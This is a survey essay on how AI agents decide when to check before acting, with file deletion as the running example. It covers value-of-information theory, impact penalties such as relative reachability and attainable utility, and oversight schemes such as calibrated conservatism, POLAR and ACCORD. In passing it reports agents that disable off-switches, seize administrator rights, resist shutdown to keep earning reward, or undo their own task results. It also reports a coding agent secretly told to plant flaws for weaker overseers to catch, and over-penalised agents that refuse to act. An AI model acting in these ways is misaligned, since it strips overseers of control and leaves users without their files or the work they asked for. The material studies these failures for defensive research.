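Neither document gives a method for deciding whether a particular fact is worth looking up. Decision theory does. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an uncertain fact for a fee, and worked out the most that a decision maker should pay. The value of the information is

*V* = E[ max over *a* of *U*(*a* | fact) ] − max over *a* of E[ *U*(*a*) ]

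where *a* is an action, *U* is how good its result is, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. In the left-hand term, the decision maker learns the fact and then chooses the best action. In the right-hand term, the decision maker has to choose one action without knowing. If the fact could not change the choice, the two terms are equal and the fact is worth nothing. An agent deciding whether to delete a document therefore has no reason to find out which font it uses.

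Suppose that deleting a file gains 10 points because it frees up space, that losing a needed file with no copy costs 500, and that keeping a file gains nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the file is needed and has no copy. If the agent deletes the file without looking, it can expect 10 − 500*p* points, which is better than keeping the file as long as *p* is below 0.02. Now suppose the agent can run a perfect check first. It will delete the file only if this is harmless, and can expect 10(1 − *p*) points. For any *p* up to 0.02, the check is therefore worth

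10(1 − *p*) − (10 − 500*p*) = 490*p*

At *p* = 0.01 that comes to 4.9 points. When *p* is above 0.02, an agent that couldn't check would keep the file and gain nothing. The check is then worth 10(1 − *p*) points, because it lets the agent delete harmless files it would otherwise have kept.

| Chance that the file is needed and has no copy | Best choice without looking | Value of a perfect check |
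|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Delete | 0.049 |
| 0.001 | Delete | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | Delete | 4.9 |
| 0.02 | Either | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | Keep | 9 |
| 0.5 | Keep | 5 |

Real checks are imperfect. If the check missed one in ten of the needed files but never raised a false alarm, it would be worth nine tenths as much as a perfect check at any *p* up to 0.02.

The agent should check when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of checking. If a query to the backup service uses 0.1 points' worth of time and computing, then at *p* = 0.01 the check is worth 4.9 points, or 49 times as much. Interrupting the user might be a burden of 5 points, which is slightly too much for one such file. But if the agent has 400 such files, it can show the user a single list. Even if reading the list is a burden of 20 points, that is only 0.05 points per file.

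The agent can also make a mistake less harmful instead of checking for one. Suppose it moves files to a recycle bin, and the user recovers nine out of ten needed files before the bin is emptied. A perfect check is then worth 49*p*, a tenth as much as before. OpenAI's preference for archiving emails instead of deleting them fits this reasoning.

This favours the agent's judgement, because the best way to check varies from file to file. A fixed rule would query the backup service about a temporary file the agent has just created, where *p* is practically zero. It would also check only the backup service when the useful step was to open the lease or ask the user. The agent can use what it has learned during the task, which the rule's author could not know.

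Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, extended the idea from looking things up to thinking. In their account, a computation has value only if it may change what the agent does next, and it takes time. Ideally, the agent would keep choosing the computation whose value most outweighed the delay it caused, and act once no computation was worth the delay. But working out the value of every possible computation also takes time. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as valuing each computation as if the agent had to act immediately after it.

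That shortcut can go wrong when facts are useful only in combination. Howard's example was a contractor who bids for a job without knowing its cost or the lowest rival bid. If the highest possible cost is 1, knowing the cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum. The gap can be much larger. Suppose a scanned contract carries an inventory number, and a separate register lists the numbers whose paper originals are in the archive. Neither is useful alone, so an agent that values one lookup at a time would skip both, even though together they would show whether the archive has the original.

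Agents built on language models don't normally calculate any of this. Training gives them habits about when to check, and the theory provides a standard for judging those habits.

### When the agent is wrong about the risk

Suppose *p* is 0.01 but the agent believes it is 0.0001. The agent then calculates that a perfect check is worth only 0.049 points. Since looking deducts 0.1 points, it deletes the file without looking. Over 1,000 such files, it destroys about ten needed documents and ends up with about 5,000 points. If it had looked every time, it would have destroyed none and ended up with 9,800.

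The agent's arithmetic was correct, but it went wrong because its decision about whether to check depended on the same belief that checking would have corrected. This is the most serious problem with letting the agent decide. Weighing the benefits and drawbacks of a check more carefully doesn't solve it, because the agent still starts from the mistaken belief. A fixed check avoids the problem because it runs whatever the agent believes. Designers can also misjudge *p* when they decide which actions need a check, but they decide once for many tasks and can revise the decision after hearing about losses from all of them.

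An agent can also wrongly keep a file. If it is more than 99% sure that a file is needed and has no copy, it will keep the file without checking. A mistake here wastes space, but the user will notice that the disk is still full and can say so, whereas it could be a year before anyone notices a wrongly deleted file.

Supporters of the agent's judgement can reply that the agent should be calibrated, meaning that when it gives files a 1% chance of being needed and uncopied, about 1% of them are. A calibrated agent would not have put the risk at 0.0001 for a folder like this one. It also doesn't need to know the exact risk, as long as it allows for being wrong. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that *p* is 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.01. Its average estimate is then 0.00109, which makes a perfect check worth about 0.53 points, over five times the points it loses by checking.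 A little self-doubt is therefore enough to make the agent check, although an overconfident agent would lack that doubt.

Agents could become calibrated by learning from outcomes. This works well when mistakes surface quickly, the agent or its developer hears about them, and new cases resemble old ones. Programming often meets these conditions, because a test can show within minutes that an edit broke something. Deleting documents usually doesn't, because the user may not discover that a contract is missing until a dispute with a supplier fourteen months later, long after the agent's task has ended. The agent would have received only a message confirming that the deletion worked, and if it learned from such messages, it would become more confident with every file it deleted without checking.

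Learning about rare losses is slow even with perfect feedback. With these numbers, skipping the check makes sense only if *p* is below about 1 in 4,900. To be 95% confident that *p* is that low, the agent would need about 14,700 deletions without a loss.

An agent can lose fewer points getting useful evidence if it checks some files at random, including ones it considers safe. If one file in a hundred is needed and uncopied, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The agent loses 30 points by checking the sample, far fewer than the 4,800 that the overconfident agent lost on 1,000 files. It has to check the sample before it deletes anything, even though its own estimate implies that checking is a waste, so somebody would probably have to build that habit into it.

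Model developers are in the best position to shape an agent's sense of when to check. They can train it on thousands of simulated drives, where software records every needed file the agent destroys. The agent would still decide what to check on the real drive. The result depends on how closely the simulated drives resemble real ones, and only controlled tests can show whether agents trained this way actually check.

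### Clues that people leave behind

An agent may also estimate what people care about from the way they have left things. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) introduced this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Their main example is a robot that has to cross a room to reach a door. A vase stands on the shortest route, and nobody has told the robot to avoid breaking it. But somebody has been living in the room, and they would probably have knocked the vase over by now if they didn't care about it. Because the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that the person has been walking around it on purpose, and do the same.

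To make the inference precise, Shah and colleagues let *θ* stand for what the person cares about and *s*₀ for the state of the room when the robot arrives. They then calculate how likely that state would be for each possible *θ*:

P(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ P(*s*₋ₜ) ∏ π(*a* | *s*, *θ*) P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

The formula sums over every history that could have led from an earlier state *s*₋ₜ to the present state *s*₀. For each step of a history, it multiplies the chance that a person with preferences *θ* would take action *a* in state *s* by the chance that this action would lead to the next state *s*′. Values of *θ* that make the present state more likely are better guesses. The robot adds the preferences it infers to the goal it was given.

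The same reasoning applies to documents. Suppose the user has cleared out a folder every spring for ten years, never deleting a needed file and deleting each unneeded one with a 30% chance each time. An unneeded file has only a 2.8% chance of surviving ten clear-outs. If the agent initially gave the old lease a 10% chance of being needed, it should raise that to about 80% on seeing that the lease survived them all. An agent could work this out from the folder's history, but no designer could have written a rule about this particular lease.

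The inference fails if nobody had a chance to disturb the object. Shah and colleagues included a test with a vase so far from the person's usual route that it would have stayed intact whether or not the person cared about it. Their method learned nothing about that vase, and the robot broke it. If the user never clears out the folder, the lease's survival is likewise no evidence, and the agent should stay at 10%. An agent might mistake this lack of evidence for a sign that nobody cares.

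The original experiments used small grid worlds, where a program could work through every possible history. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced that calculation with neural networks that estimate what probably happened just before a given state. In physics simulations, their method could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a robot performing it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treated the state of the world as one form of human feedback, alongside demonstrations, corrections and spoken instructions.

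Unlike these methods, an agent built on a language model can guess why someone might name a folder "Audit 2027" without simulating the past, because it was trained on a great deal of text about how people keep their files. But it has to list the directory to see the name, and it can misread what it finds, which is why OpenAI tells its models to keep their inferences separate from what users have said. The clues also become less reliable as agents do more of the work. If last month's agent wrongly deleted half the contracts on a drive, this month's agent may see the gaps and infer that the user doesn't care about contracts.

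## Penalising side effects instead of listing checks

Supporters of impact measures want protection that depends less on whether a rule's designer or the agent thought of a particular loss. They subtract a general penalty from the agent's task reward for changing the world, or for reducing what it can still do. Deleting a file's only copy then carries a much larger penalty than deleting a file that has another copy, so the agent has a reason to look for backups without being told to.

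This proposal defines all four parts of a check at once. Every action triggers the check. The relevant facts are those that affect the penalty for side effects, and an action passes if its benefit to the task exceeds that penalty. The agent enforces the check itself by weighing the penalty when it chooses what to do.

### A general cost for change

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its designers reward it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. They can penalise it for breaking the vase, but it could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and they can't name every harm in advance.

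Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. The simplest penalty is the distance between the present state of the world and its state when the agent started. But an agent with this penalty would resist all change, including changes made by people. A better penalty would compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive.

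Even then, the result depends on how the designers describe the world. A spinning fan changes constantly if the description records the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring which states of the world the agent can still bring about. They define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

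*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over *π* of E[ *γ*^*N* ]

where *π* is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), *N* is the number of steps that *π* takes to get from *x* to *y*, and E is the average over chance events. The discount *γ* is a number above 0 and at most 1. If it is 1, *R* is the chance of ever reaching *y* under the best policy. If it is slightly below 1, states that take longer to reach count for slightly less.

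Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max( *R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0 )

Here *s* is the state after the agent's action and *s*′ is the baseline state that the designers compare it with. *S* is the set of all possible states, |*S*| is the number of states in it, and the sum runs over every state *y* in *S*. Because of the maximum with 0, the agent is penalised for states that become harder to reach but not rewarded for states that become easier to reach. Its total reward at each step is *r* − *β* × *d*, where *r* is the reward for the task and *β* is the weight of the penalty.

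Suppose the user has a single file, which is either on the disk or not and either backed up or not, making four possible states. The agent can copy the file from the disk to the backup, restore it from the backup, or delete either copy. Let *γ* be 1 and let the baseline be the state that would result from doing nothing. The agent can reach all four states as long as at least one copy exists, but once both are gone, it can reach only the state it is in.

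| Before the deletion | After the deletion | States still reachable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the disk, with a backup | Only in the backup | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| On the disk, without a backup | Gone | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |

The formula doesn't mention backups, yet its penalty for deleting the file is zero in one case and 0.75 in the other. The formula therefore explains why the backup matters, which a rule such as "check for a backup" doesn't.

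### The agent still has to look

The formula doesn't determine which row of the table applies. Suppose freeing the space is worth 0.1, *β* is 1, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the file has no backup. Deleting the file without looking has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025, which is better than leaving the file alone. Looking first, and deleting the file only if there is a backup, has an expected value of 0.09, before subtracting the time and effort of looking. Looking is therefore better if that time and effort are worth less than 0.065. The penalty provides the harm done by a wrong deletion, which is one input to this value-of-information calculation. The agent has to estimate the 10% itself, so an overconfident agent may still not look.

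The agent could also copy the file to the backup and then delete it from the disk. Neither step makes any state unreachable, so the penalty is 0 whether or not the file was already backed up. Copying the file first is a precaution that replaces the check a rule would require, and it is a good one for most documents. It might not be for a confidential personnel file, because more people could have access to the backup than to the original folder.

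In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that an agent has to calculate its impact from its own imperfect picture of the world, and warn that this could give it an incentive to distort that picture. In the document example, an agent that assumes every file has a backup would calculate a penalty of 0 and never check for one. Designers can avoid this while they train the agent on simulated drives, where software can calculate the penalty from the true state, but nobody has the true state of a real drive.

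### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays for any change in its ability to pursue them. For an action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) |

where ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal *i* if it took the given action now and then pursued only that goal. The sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The agent's reward becomes

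*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where *R* is the reward for the task, *λ* is the weight of the penalty, and Scale(*s*) is the sum of all the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅). Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty comparable when the auxiliary goals use larger or smaller numbers.

The vertical bars mean that increases count as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Relative reachability would not penalise that, because it counts only losses. This formula would also penalise an agent working on a drive for giving itself administrator rights.

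Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. The one-file drive shows why. Suppose each goal gives each of the four states a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent's ability to pursue a goal is the best score it can still reach. Before the agent deletes the only copy, it can reach all four states, and the best of their scores averages 0.8. Afterwards it can reach only one state, whose score averages 0.5. The deletion lowers the best reachable score for a random goal unless "both copies gone" is the state that goal scores highest, which is true of one goal in four. With five random goals, the chance that the deletion lowers none of their best scores is only about 1 in 1,000.

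### The early experiments

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves from square to square. In each, the agent could complete its task with or without one kind of bad behaviour: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase and then letting it break, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An agent with the new penalty and a perfect model of the room behaved well in all five. An agent using relative reachability, as they set it up, failed the off-switch and vase tests. An agent with no penalty failed the first three.

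A version that learned from experience, without a model, failed the off-switch test. It normally used 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough in the crate test. The weight *λ* mattered more than the number of goals. With *λ* above 1, the agent never finished by reaching its goal, because ending the task would also have ended its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals.

These rooms had a few dozen states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. They thought impact measures needed more research before being able to work in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, whose environments have billions of states. The agent earned points for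 building or removing patterns of one colour. Its side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which did not affect its reward.

| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Removing | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

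A single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, was enough. Using more than two made the results worse, and Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why. They also tried simply penalising every changed cell. In two of the three static tasks, this prevented more side effects than their own method but earned less reward. Where cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

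This was progress at the time, but the results don't carry over directly to the user's documents. The researchers scored the agents in the same environments used for training. They also said they hadn't tested partially observable settings, where the agent can't see the whole state. An agent that doesn't know whether a backup exists is in such a setting.

### Choosing what to compare with

An impact measure is supposed to spare designers from listing harms, but they still have to make several other choices. One is the baseline, the state against which the agent's impact is measured. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, each of which can fail in a different way.

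| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Possible failure with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent stops a colleague from deleting her own draft |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent frees the space, then restores the files |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent moves a contract to a folder that the system empties overnight |

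The first two failures occurred in their gridworlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would be irreversible. The agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.8 without any penalty.

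In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With the inaction baseline and a discount below 1, relative reachability made the agent collect the reward and then undo the rescue by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The agent again scored 0, whereas an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. In both gridworlds, an agent penalised against a badly chosen baseline scored lower than one with no penalty.

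The stepwise baseline removes both failures because it penalises each action only once, when the agent takes it. But it can miss delayed harm. Moving a contract to the overnight folder is easy to reverse, so the move brings almost no penalty. When the system later empties the folder, the baseline already includes the contract being there, so its loss brings no penalty either. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts. Before moving the contract, the agent simulates one future in which it moves the contract and then does nothing, and another in which it does nothing from the start. The contract disappears only in the first, so the agent is penalised for the loss when it makes the move. This fix requires a model that predicts what the system will do overnight.

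Some offsetting is desirable, however. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. It should close the door behind it, or the wind may knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. Similarly, an agent that unlocks a shared folder to delete old files would have no incentive to lock it again.

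One proposed fix is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. The agent would then leave the vase off the belt but still close the door. Lindner and colleagues objected that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off, and that many tasks have no clear finished state. They considered the problem unsolved and wanted a causal model that separates the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from temporary changes it made along the way.

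Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. If an agent driving a car stops acting on a bend, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that, since the crash is part of the baseline, the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Stopping can also do harm when an agent is moving a folder and has removed the files from one drive but not yet written them to the other. Designers have to choose a safer default for each kind of task, such as "finish the move" for this one.

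### Measuring the loss

Designers also have to choose how to measure a deviation from the baseline. Measuring only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase is penalised as heavily as breaking a hundred. In a gridworld where the agent had to push a box out of its way, an agent penalised this way scored 0 with every baseline. It couldn't restore the exact starting position whichever way it pushed the box, so it took the shortest path and wedged the box in a corner. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1.

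Relative reachability has a weakness of the same kind when there are many files. Suppose a drive holds *n* independent files without backups, each with the four states from the example. The drive as a whole has 4ⁿ states. Destroying one file leaves a quarter of them reachable, destroying two leaves a sixteenth, and destroying *k* gives a total penalty of

1 − (1/4)^*k*

The first lost file adds 0.75 to the penalty, the second 0.19 and the third 0.05. After a few losses, deleting the rest of the drive would add almost nothing to the agent's penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help. A designer could also switch to attainable utility with one auxiliary goal per file, so that every loss counted equally.

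Using auxiliary goals still requires deciding what matters. If a designer chose only goals about free disk space, the agent would not be penalised for deleting the only copy of a file. Random goals avoid such gaps but treat all losses alike, so losing a contract is penalised no more than losing a holiday photo. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose agent is penalised for the total mass of its waste. The agent may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. To prevent this, the designers have to specify which effects are bad, and they may get that wrong just as they may get a list of checks wrong.

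The same applies to harm that the user wants. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They argue that the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small reward for taking a shorter path should not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. If a user asks an agent to permanently erase old customer records, the erasure itself incurs the highest penalty, so the agent will do it only if the designers have made the reward large enough.

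### What the description leaves out

An impact measure can only penalise changes that appear in its description of the world. Suppose the description of a drive includes files and backups but not the links in other people's documents. If deleting and restoring a file gives it a new address, a colleague's link breaks, but the penalty is still 0. If the description also leaves out backups, the measure can't distinguish deleting a backed-up file from deleting the only copy. Designers therefore still have to think of backups, but they put them in the description instead of a rule.

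Reading can also have effects that a description misses. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies language-model agents for which reading something can remove a later option. A "trap read" can rule out a change that the agent needs to make, and the agent can't undo this within the task. According to the paper, recent evaluations that account for side effects have focused on calls that change the state, and have counted reads as wasted calls at most. A side-effect penalty that applies only to writes would not discourage trap reads.

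A more detailed description isn't always better. Lindner and colleagues explain that many environments are chaotic, so small actions lead to large differences later. An agent that could predict all these differences would be penalised heavily for everything it did and might stop acting altogether. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures, though they knew of no method that did this.

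Naiff and Goel note that both relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the *agent* can bring about. If an agent moved the user's contracts to a private workspace and deleted the originals, the penalty would be close to 0 because the agent could still restore every file. But the user wouldn't know where the files went, and so would have lost them.

### How heavy the penalty should be

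In the one-file example, with a reward of 0.1 for freeing the space, an agent that knows there is no backup will still delete the file if *β* is below about 0.13. With no discount, the designers can set *β* as high as they like. But if *γ* is 0.99, deleting a file that has a backup also carries a penalty of about 0.005 times *β*, because restoring it takes a step. An agent with *β* above about 20 would then refuse to delete anything.

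A range from 0.13 to 20 is wide, but the range of weights that work can be much narrower in larger problems. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. The usual advice is to start with a very high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer misses it and goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice the damage, since some of it appears much later. One alternative is for the agent to ask a person when the penalty is high, instead of refusing to act.

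### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let software set the weight from experience. Their method also suits language-model agents, which usually have no numerical reward or list of states while they work. The main agent proposes several actions, and each receives a score *U* for how useful it is. One of them, *a*₀, is a safe default such as leaving the file alone. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple programs, then score each proposal. The penalty adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default:

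Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ | *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀) |

where *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*. The software picks the action with the highest *U* − *λ* × Δ. After each action it learns the loss *ℓ*, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and adjusts the weight:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*)

Here *α* is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 0.05 and *η* at 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action.

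Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions the average loss is at most

*α* + ( (*λ*ₘₐₓ − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1 ) / *n*

where *λ*₀ is the starting weight and *λ*ₘₐₓ is the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. The second term shrinks as *n* grows. If *λ*ₘₐₓ is 3, *λ*₀ is 0, and *α* and *η* are as above, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6% after 1,100. The proof works for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It assumes that the default never does harm, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the default, and that the software learns the true loss after each action.

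The main experiment used 300 real programming problems from SWE-bench Lite. A coding agent wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to plant a flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model scored the solutions in ten calls, each with only a small sample of the project's files.

| Method | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution (the default) | 0% | 12.0% |
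| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but safety sharply limited how many problems it solved. At the 5% target, its solve rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher than the default's, out of a possible gain of 17 points.

The trade-off was milder in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games annotated for ethical violations. In one game, setting a target of 10% lowered the violation rate from 21.5% without oversight to 10.9%, and the reward from 54.0 to 49.0. In another, the same target lowered the violation rate from 30% to 8.2% but cut the reward by 24%.

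Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable weight with a fixed one, in a gridworld where the number of animals an agent might harm varied with the seasons. At nearly the same overall rate of harm, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62. A fixed weight can't suit both seasons, and in a test run during the safe winter season, the agent using it once waited 33 steps in a row, while the other never waited more than 12.

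For deleting documents, the main difficulty is finding out whether a deletion caused a loss, since a user may not miss a contract for over a year. If the software treats silence as success, then with the numbers above it would lower the weight from 3 to 0 over 200 deletions, and the agent would then ignore its overseers. Overman and Bayati prove a version of the bound for delayed feedback, but this version is looser by the longest delay, counted in actions, divided by *n*. If the agent deletes 10,000 files before the first loss is discovered, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

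Overman and Bayati acknowledge that true losses often arrive late or rarely, and that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to rare disasters. A target of 1% would allow 100 lost documents in 10,000 deletions, and losing a shopping list would count the same as losing the only signed contract.

The overseers need information too. If none of them checks whether a backup exists, they may score deleting a backed-up file the same as deleting the only copy. The software can still meet its target by raising the penalty's weight until the agent leaves most files alone, but the user's disk will stay full.

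### Other tests on language-model agents

Impact measures come from reinforcement learning, where designers can build a penalty into an agent's training. For language-model agents, researchers have mostly studied side effects when evaluating models, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes, and few have tested a penalty directly.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports one such test. Its agents do each other favours that bypass the intended workflow, and some requests are traps that can harm an absent team. When the researchers penalised favours that harmed that team, the share of trap favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of requests that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by the same amount. The penalty worked partly by making agents less helpful. It also covered one harm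 that the researchers had named beforehand, so the experiment doesn't test whether a general penalty would catch harms that nobody had named.

The researchers then tried giving agents automatic feedback about errors that earlier favours had caused. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) score how reversible an action is before an agent takes it. Their software searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. A step that fully reverses the action scores close to 1, a partial remedy such as a refund minus a fee scores less, and an action with no remedy scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

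Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points out of 1, while the two strongest scored lower. The strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 in the shop. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the software may have stopped damage that they don't show. But customers often want things that can't be undone, and reversibility alone doesn't distinguish a mistaken cancellation from one the customer asked for.

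POLAR also depends on knowledge that people wrote down. For each tool, an expert states by hand which other tool reverses it, under what condition, and how much is lost. The software checks the condition against the current state of the company's database. To let an agent delete files that have backups, the expert would have to write that deletion is reversible if a backup exists, and the software would have to check for one before each deletion.

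## Dividing the choice between designers, agent and user

POLAR splits a check between an expert, who writes the conditions, and software, which looks up the facts. Supporters of a divided choice favour this kind of split, which gives each part of a check to the person or system best placed to settle it. Researchers have divided checks in three main ways.

| Design | Trigger | Scope | Pass rule | Enforcement |
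|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second agent investigates | Designers: every write action | Second agent | Second agent, with the designers' checklist | Software outside the agent, up to a limit |
| A model drafts a policy for the task | Designers: every tool call | Drafting model, using information the designers trust | Drafting model, sometimes with the user's approval | Software outside the agent |
| The agent questions the user | Designers: anything the agent doesn't know it may change | Agent | User | The agent's own planning program |

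### A second agent that looks before each write

Jiang and colleagues designed ACCORD for requests that leave out something the user takes for granted. In their main example, a user asks an agent to order the items on a checklist that came by email. The shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing, so an agent that places the order without checking the cart will buy those too. The request doesn't mention them, but the agent would find them if it looked.

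ACCORD pauses the order while a second agent rereads the record of the task so far and checks the cart. The software blocks any write action the second agent attempts.

The designers give the second agent a checklist. It has to copy word for word every explicit constraint in the request, such as a date or a recipient, and confirm that the action satisfies each one. It also has to find anything the main agent has assumed, such as which of two Johns the user meant, and look up the correct answer. If it rejects the action, it directs the main agent to evidence without giving its own opinion, and the main agent proposes a new action. The software also treats reporting a task as finished as a write action, so the second agent does a final check before the task ends.

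Jiang and colleagues based the design on their study of failed runs by a GPT-5-mini agent in AppWorld and in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Of 30 failures in ALFWorld, they attributed 8 to missing facts, 20 to overlooked facts and 2 to other causes, compared with 11, 10 and 9 in AppWorld. The agent often missed facts because it assumed what a note or document contained without opening it. It also stopped looking too soon. In one run, it had to delete a payment card from several apps, but it deleted the card from one and never checked whether the others stored it.

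These counts are rough. A Claude model labelled the AppWorld failures and picked one main cause for each. A script labelled the ALFWorld failures by matching standard phrases in the record. If an agent had seen enough of the objects it needed but hadn't finished the job, the script usually counted the failure as an overlooked fact. An agent that picked up an apple and never washed it would be counted this way, although it may have planned badly instead. The figure of 20 is therefore probably too high.

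### How much the second agent adds

ACCORD raised the share of tasks completed with every model that Jiang and colleagues tried. On AppWorld's harder set of tasks, GPT-5-mini went from 42.0% to 62.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 73.4% to 84.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, from 63.1% to 69.8%. On ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini and the Qwen model each gained 7.4 percentage points. Before each action, ACCORD's second agent lists what the record shows about the surroundings, but it doesn't approve or reject the action. The main agent chooses again after seeing the list.

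Besides the second agent, ACCORD includes two instructions to the main agent. The first is to inspect actual content before acting instead of guessing, and the second is to survey every available app at the start. Jiang and colleagues measured the effects of these instructions separately with GPT-5-mini.

| Version | Standard AppWorld tasks | Harder AppWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.7% | 42.0% |
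| With the instruction to survey | 61.9% | – |
| With the instruction to inspect | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| With both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| With both instructions and the second agent | 78.0% | 62.6% |

Surveying the apps at the start did not help by itself. Jiang and colleagues explain that the agent collects these facts before it knows which action it will take. By the time it acts, the useful facts it found are many steps back, and others are still missing.

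The instructions account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained on the harder tasks. The second agent added only 2.2 points there, though it added 6.0 on the standard tasks. This partly supports leaving checking to the agent, because the main agent achieved much of the full system's gain on its own once designers told it to check, though it did need that instruction.

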